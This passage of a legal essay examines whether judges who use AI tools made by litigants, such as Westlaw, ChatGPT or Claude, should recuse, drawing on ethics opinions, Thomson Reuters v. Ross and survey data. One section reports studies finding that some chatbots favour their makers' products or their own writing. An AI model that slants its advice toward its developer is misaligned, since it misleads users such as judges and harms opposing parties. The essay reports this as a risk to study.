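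Exceptions can include a bank loan on unusually favourable terms or a case that would substantially change what the judge pays. The committee thought that an extra 60 cents a month on a utility bill was too little to matter, but that a rise from $10 to $20 was substantial. It also said that judges who rent property to or from a party should withdraw unless the parties agree otherwise.

The committee listed several considerations that explain these results. Nobody on the committee has applied them to AI, but they distinguish fairly well between the ways in which courts get AI tools:

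| Consideration | Standard Westlaw subscription | Free trial for one court's judges | Pilot run with a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the terms standard and open to anyone? | Largely | No | Usually not |
| Could the deal change during the case? | Only at renewal | Yes, when the trial ends | Yes, if the court is deciding whether to expand it |
| How much is at stake? | Little for any one judge | Little | Depends on the contract |
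| Is there a personal, continuing relationship? | No | Possibly, with the vendor's trainers | Often, because users give feedback |
| Is anything else unusual? | Courts have used it for decades | The vendor hopes to win a customer | The court helps improve the product |

A judge with a standard subscription is like a utility customer, but a judge in the third column is more like a business partner and would have a harder time explaining why she should hear the vendor's case while her court was deciding whether to renew. Los Angeles judges stay out of the contract negotiations over Learned Hand, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because their opinion of the tool will influence the decision.

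No published federal ethics opinion appears to address a judge who uses a party's AI. The committee's Opinion No. 118, published in February 2026, is about public speech and civic activities, according to Abusive Discretion, a blog about judicial conduct. Ohio's ethics board has published a guide to AI for lawyers and judges, which covers topics including competence, confidentiality and candour to courts, according to Cleveland Law Library's *New AI Ethics Guide* (2026). Pennsylvania's guidance on generative AI is also general. But according to Pennsylvania JEAB's *General Ethics Guidance No. 2-2025* (2025), a judge there can ask the ethics board for an opinion on her own situation, and following it gives her more protection from discipline than following general guidance.

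### When every judge has the same conflict

Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict may hear a case if every other available judge would have a conflict too. The Federal Judicial Center treats this rule as one of the ground rules for interpreting the recusal statute. The best-known example is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which the Supreme Court ruled on the pay of federal judges, including its own members, because otherwise no court could have heard the case.

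If using Westlaw were a conflict of interest, the rule of necessity would probably apply, since almost all American judges use it. The rule would help much less with particular AI products, because plenty of judges have never used them. A judge who uses ChatGPT every day would therefore have to justify hearing a case against OpenAI by arguing that she is an ordinary customer.

### How England decides

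English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the judge was biased, a test the House of Lords settled in *Porter v Magill* (2001). This is close to the American appearance rule, but English law is more lenient about small financial interests. A financial interest in the outcome normally disqualifies a judge automatically, though the Court of Appeal said in *Locabail* (1999) that a trivial one could be ignored. An English judge who owns one share in a huge company might therefore be able to hear a case from which an American federal judge would have to step aside.

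When a judge is a customer of a party, the two systems usually reach the same result. In *Taylor v Lawrence* (2002), the losing side objected that the judge had used the other side's solicitors for his own will. The Court of Appeal saw no real possibility of bias. A judge is less close to a company whose software he uses than to solicitors he confides in.

England's judges also have less choice about their software. Microsoft's Copilot Chat came with a routine update to every judicial device, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. If having the tool created a conflict of interest, all of them would be disqualified from cases against Microsoft.

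### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The best real example is a lawsuit in which courts that use Westlaw ruled for its owner, Thomson Reuters. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered plain-English legal questions with quotations from court rulings, which anyone may copy. To train the engine, Ross needed examples of good and bad answers. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters's editors write and place above each ruling.

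Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected its defence of fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. On September 29, 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld his ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

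The judges used Westlaw openly. At the oral argument in June 2026, Judge Emil Bove asked Ross's lawyer how its product differed from "what happens when I log into Westlaw in the morning", according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026). Nobody mentioned recusal at the argument, and the case history in the appeals court's opinion, Montgomery-Reeves's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), doesn't mention it either. It appears that nobody asked any of the judges to withdraw, though the docket goes back six years and could contain a request.

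A request would probably have failed. The judges were ordinary users of a standard product that their court pays for, and they would have struggled to find a neutral substitute, since Lexis had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters's arguments. West, which Thomson Reuters owns, also publishes the volumes that federal courts cite for their own decisions, as the panel did in this opinion.

It isn't clear which side's victory would benefit a Westlaw customer. Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, and competition might have brought courts lower prices or better tools. But Thomson Reuters's lawyer argued that if anyone could copy headnotes, companies would have no reason to keep paying people to write them, which might worry judges who value headnotes. Judges were also connected to the case because headnotes are written from their opinions. Ross's lawyer told Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves that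 Westlaw had "copied Your Honor's work". But judges have no copyright in their rulings, so none of them stood to gain from this connection.

The facts in the opinion also give an ordinary legal explanation for the result. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Its lawyer agreed at oral argument that it was a direct competitor, which weighs heavily against fair use. Bibas had also left most of the dispute for a jury in 2023 before changing his mind two years later, and a Westlaw subscription can't explain that change.

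Critics of the appeals court's decision have a legal argument. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect words when there are only a few ways to express an idea. There may well be only a few ways to state a legal rule in one sentence.

Relying on headnotes every day may still influence judges in a subtler way, by making it easier for them to appreciate the skill in writing them. But recusal can't solve this problem, because nearly every American judge and lawyer relies on headnotes, including any likely replacement.

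### How often an appeals panel includes a user

If using a party's AI disqualified judges, it would affect many cases. The federal survey by Jaitley and colleagues found that 38.4 percent of judges had used Westlaw's AI features at work. At that rate, roughly 77 percent of randomly selected three-judge panels would include at least one user (1 − 0.616³).

| Tool | Judges who have used it | Panels with at least one user | Panels with at least one weekly or daily user |
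|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI features | 38.4% | 77% | 35% |
| ChatGPT | 28.6% | 64% | 13% |
| CoCounsel | 20.6% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 39% | 8% |
| Claude | 0.9% | 3% | 0% |

These calculations assume that appeals judges use AI as much as other federal judges, which is a guess because only six appeals judges answered the survey. The calculations also assume that the judges who didn't answer resemble those who did.

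The third assumption is that judges on a panel decide independently whether to use the AI. This is probably wrong, because judges on the same court get the same subscriptions and talk to each other. In an extreme case, if 76.8 percent of judges in half the circuits used Westlaw's AI and nobody in the other half did, the average would still be 38.4 percent, but only 49 percent of panels would include a user. Such clustering would make the real figures lower than those in the table.

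The figures are too low for other reasons as well. The survey is a year old, and the calculation leaves out law clerks, who probably use AI more than judges do. It also leaves out models built into other products. For example, Judge Xavier Rodriguez used Claude through Merlin, the document-search software he tried on his trial record, and the Claude figure doesn't count that kind of use. A judge could get advice from a model made by a party to the case without opening that party's app.

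The numbers measure how common contact with these products is, but not how often it influences anyone or whether a particular panel includes a user. They are still a strong argument against treating any past use as a conflict. Such a rule would disqualify more than a quarter of federal judges from every case against OpenAI, including judges who tried ChatGPT once. It would also leave AI cases mainly to judges who have avoided the technology, who aren't a neutral group either.

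### Free access and vendor training

A free product raises a concern only if the offer is special. Anyone can use the basic version of ChatGPT for free, so a judge who does so gets no favour. But Judge Allison Goddard tried CoCounsel and Vincent through trials offered to the judges of her court, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Trying products this way is sensible, and Goddard has been more open about it than most. Still, access offered only to judges is more like a loan on unusually favourable terms than an ordinary bank account. If Thomson Reuters, which makes CoCounsel, had a case before a judge who was trying the product, she would do well to tell the parties or stop using it until the case ended.

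Training is a more lasting link between courts and AI companies. In late October 2025 the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts launched a programme to teach judges about AI. In the federal survey, 45.5 percent of judges said their own court administration had not provided AI training, and another 15.7 percent weren't sure.

The partnership with a nonprofit gives the programme some independence, and judges benefit from understanding AI. But a vendor's interests could affect what it chooses to teach. Even an accurate course could spend more time on the dangers of general chatbots than on the errors of legal research products, which Thomson Reuters sells. The programme has no known connection to the judges in *Ross*. Still, it began while Thomson Reuters was asking a federal appeals court for a major ruling on AI, which shows that a company can train judges and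 litigate at the same time.

In Opinion No. 67, the federal judiciary's ethics committee warns judges about privately funded seminars whose sponsor is in a lawsuit related to the seminar's subject. By the same reasoning, a judge could attend an AI vendor's general course, but not one on copyright and AI training while the vendor was litigating that question.

In Opinion No. 87, the committee also advised that a judge may not teach lawyers about practice in her own court for a profit-making sponsor, even unpaid, because the sponsor would be profiting from her office. The committee objected to seminars marketed aggressively with judges' photographs and hints of special access to them. The same reasoning would apply to a judge who recommends an AI product in the vendor's advertising. Her recommendation seems to threaten her appearance of neutrality more than using the product would, because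 she has publicly put her reputation behind it.

### What a judge knows from using the product

A judge who has used a chatbot for a year knows things about it that no witness has testified to. The recusal statute covers personal knowledge only when it concerns disputed facts in the case, so general familiarity with the chatbot is no more of a problem than driving experience is in a car accident case.

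A judge's own use of a company's AI becomes a problem when she has seen what the parties disagree about. Suppose a family says that ChatGPT discussed self-harm without first showing a warning, and OpenAI says that it showed one. A judge who remembers such a warning from her own account has evidence that the family can't question. She may also be wrong about what the family saw, because OpenAI could have added the warning later or shown it only to some users.

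Bove's question in *Ross* is a good example of how judges can handle their own experience with AI. He told Ross's lawyer that he was giving him a chance "to explain on the record" what was so different about its product. The lawyer conceded that users would find the two products similar at some level, but pointed out that Ross's engine answered only with quotations and so couldn't make cases up. Later Bove asked Thomson Reuters's lawyer what the record contained about the training technology. Because he raised the comparison openly, both sides knew what he was thinking and could correct him.

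Goddard and her clerks experimented more directly by giving ChatGPT and Claude a public complaint and motion to dismiss from the case of a person without a lawyer. They asked for a draft opposition to see how litigants might use the tools. This is a good way for judges to learn about chatbots in general, but in a lawsuit about ChatGPT's legal advice, the same experiment would amount to collecting evidence.

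### When the ruling could affect the court's own tools

A court that has reorganised its work around a company's AI has a stronger link to the company than a court that only uses it, because a ruling that took the product away would disrupt its work. For example, the New York Times has asked a federal court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that contain its articles. If a judge's staff relied every day on a tool built on those models, the order would disrupt her own chambers.

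The recusal statute covers any interest that the outcome could "substantially" affect. A few weeks of inconvenience while a court changes supplier probably wouldn't count, just as 60 cents a month on a utility bill doesn't. But the ethics committee said it matters whether each side can go elsewhere. A court whose software works with several companies' models could switch quickly. Québec's Superior Court, which needed several weeks to retest its chatbots after Microsoft changed the underlying model, would find switching harder.

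Courts can also depend on a company's restraint. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

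The ruling was about military security, but part of its reasoning applies to courts. If a company can change a model after a customer has started using it, a judge who uses the model in that company's own case is trusting a party to the case not to change it. This would apply to any company that runs the model on its own servers. It doesn't follow from the ruling that Anthropic would tamper with a court's tool.

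### Judges' chats as evidence

Conversations that judges have with a chatbot can also be preserved or handed over in a lawsuit against the company that runs it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. News organisations suing the company over copyright had argued that the deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered the free version and ordinary paid accounts, but not the products that OpenAI sells to large organisations and universities. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. Wang later ordered it to give the news organisations 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

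The order did not exempt judges. If a law clerk had used a personal account that summer to discuss a pending case and then deleted the chat, a company with its own cases in many courts would still have had a copy. Removing names helps, but a detailed description can still identify an unusual lawsuit. Nobody has reported that the saved conversations included a judge's chat, and any one chat was unlikely to be in the sample.

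A company's storage of judges' chats is mainly a confidentiality problem. A judge whose own chats were in the saved data would have a slight personal interest in a dispute over who could see them, but she would share it with hundreds of millions of other users, so it would be a weak reason for recusal. Courts have a better reason to buy accounts with strict limits on what the company keeps, instead of leaving staff to use personal ones.

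### Asking a model about its maker

The link between a court and an AI company is most serious when a judge asks the company's model for advice on a case where the company is a party. The model's output then contributes to the decision, and the company, which has a stake in the result, has shaped that output.

There is some evidence that models can favour their makers. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots from five companies with 660 prompts designed to reveal manipulative behaviour, including a preference for the developer's own products, and found that preference in some of the models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own writing also tended to rate it more highly. If a company's lawyers draft a brief with the company's model and the judge uses the same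 model to assess it, the model might therefore rate the brief a little too highly. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested advice on a lawsuit.

Companies can also try to train this bias out. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, says that Claude should assess Anthropic as even-handedly as it would anyone else. It also says that Claude should weigh legal and financial harm to Anthropic when deciding how to act. The two instructions are compatible, since the second mainly concerns Claude's own conduct. But Anthropic's opponent in a lawsuit would have good reason to object if the judge took advice from a model given both instructions.

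Courts could test whether a model favours its maker by giving it the same briefs twice, once with its maker as the defendant and once with a competitor, and counting how often it recommends ruling for the defendant. Suppose it did so in 60 of 100 cases with its maker's name and 52 with the competitor's. That difference could easily be chance if the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the court would need several hundred cases to be confident. The model might also recognise a well-known dispute despite the changed names. An individual judge can't run this test before each ruling, but the Federal Judicial Center or a university could run it for all courts.

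Recusal is a poor remedy for the risk that a judge will consult a company's chatbot in a case about that company, because she has done nothing wrong until she asks it about the case. The rules on outside advice fit better because they let judges consult only disinterested experts. However one classifies chatbots in other cases, OpenAI's chatbot is plainly not disinterested in a case about OpenAI.

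### Recusals in AI cases so far

On February 24, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson of the federal court in San Francisco withdrew from a copyright suit that authors had brought against Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies. She wrote only "finding myself disqualified", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge recuses in authors' copyright suit against AI companies* (2026). The court's spokesperson had nothing to add, and two people close to the case said nobody had told them why. Section 455 can disqualify a judge because of shares, relatives, former colleagues and much else, so her withdrawal is not evidence that using AI creates a conflict.

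A short explanation would have been useful, though. If she had withdrawn because of a connection to AI, other judges with the same connection would have wanted to know. Judges may have good reasons to keep family or health matters private, but they could name the general category, such as "financial interest", without revealing anything sensitive.

Other requests for recusal look more like tactics. In a case described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a judge notified a lawyer on September 8, 2025, that she might have broken Rule 11. The lawyer's clients then asked the judge to withdraw. He refused on September 23, six days before the hearing on a possible penalty. A broad rule against judges who use AI would give lawyers in this position another argument for recusal, and even failed requests take time.

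### Which remedies are worth having

Disclosure matters more here than in ordinary cases. Under the appearance rule, a judge who explains a possible conflict on the record can stay on the case if the parties agree, so disclosure can settle the matter at the start. A judge should mention a free trial that a party arranged, a pilot that her court is running with that party, or her own appearance in its marketing, because the parties can't easily find these out. She doesn't need to announce every subscription.

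Judges who disclose their use of AI can draw criticism, even when no party to the case made the tool. In February 2026, an appeals court reviewing Rodriguez's Texas election case noted that he had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI in a case on Texas election law. The panel wasn't sure it was the same case but still warned against letting AI replace legal judgment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Judges who see colleagues criticised for disclosing AI use will be less inclined to disclose their own.

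**Buying from several vendors** makes dependence less of a problem, since the court can switch from one company's model to another's. It helps little when the whole industry has the same interest in a ruling. In March 2026 Ross wrote to the Third Circuit that Anthropic's filings against the Pentagon confirmed the importance of AI training to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Anthropic wasn't a party to *Ross*, but a broad ruling on fair use would affect every company that trains models on copyrighted work. In such a case, a judge would gain very little by using a competitor's model instead of the party's.

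**Court-owned tools** offer more protection. When a court runs a model inside its own network, as New Jersey's courts do, the maker can't read what judges type or quietly change the model. But the court can't remove a preference that the maker trained into it, and somebody still has to test and update the model. Few courts could afford to run their own model just to avoid conflicts of interest, but avoiding them is a good additional reason for a court that already wants its own system for confidentiality.

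**Keeping a party's model out of its own case** is the best of the four options. A judge hearing a case against OpenAI, and her staff, would not use OpenAI's models for research, summaries or drafting in that case, but could still use them in other work. This addresses the risks that the model gives biased advice and that prompts reach a party, and nobody would have to recuse. It would inconvenience most judges very little, though it would affect judges more in San Francisco, where many of these lawsuits are.

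The rule needs an exception for ordinary searches of a legal database, because *Ross* shows how hard it would be to find a database whose owner has no interest in the case. The exception should not cover AI-written summaries in Westlaw, since the judge can read the cases herself. The rule also has to cover models inside other companies' products, so court contracts should require vendors to say which models they use and to let the court switch one off. Federal courts already have software that checks the parties in each new case against a list of the judge's investments. Adding AI suppliers to that list would warn chambers of a conflict before anyone used the AI.

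In disputes that affect the whole AI industry, such as whether companies may train on copyrighted books, the safest course is for the court to use no generative AI for anything that bears on the outcome. The Committee on Codes of Conduct could give this guidance in an opinion about as long as its opinion on oil royalties.
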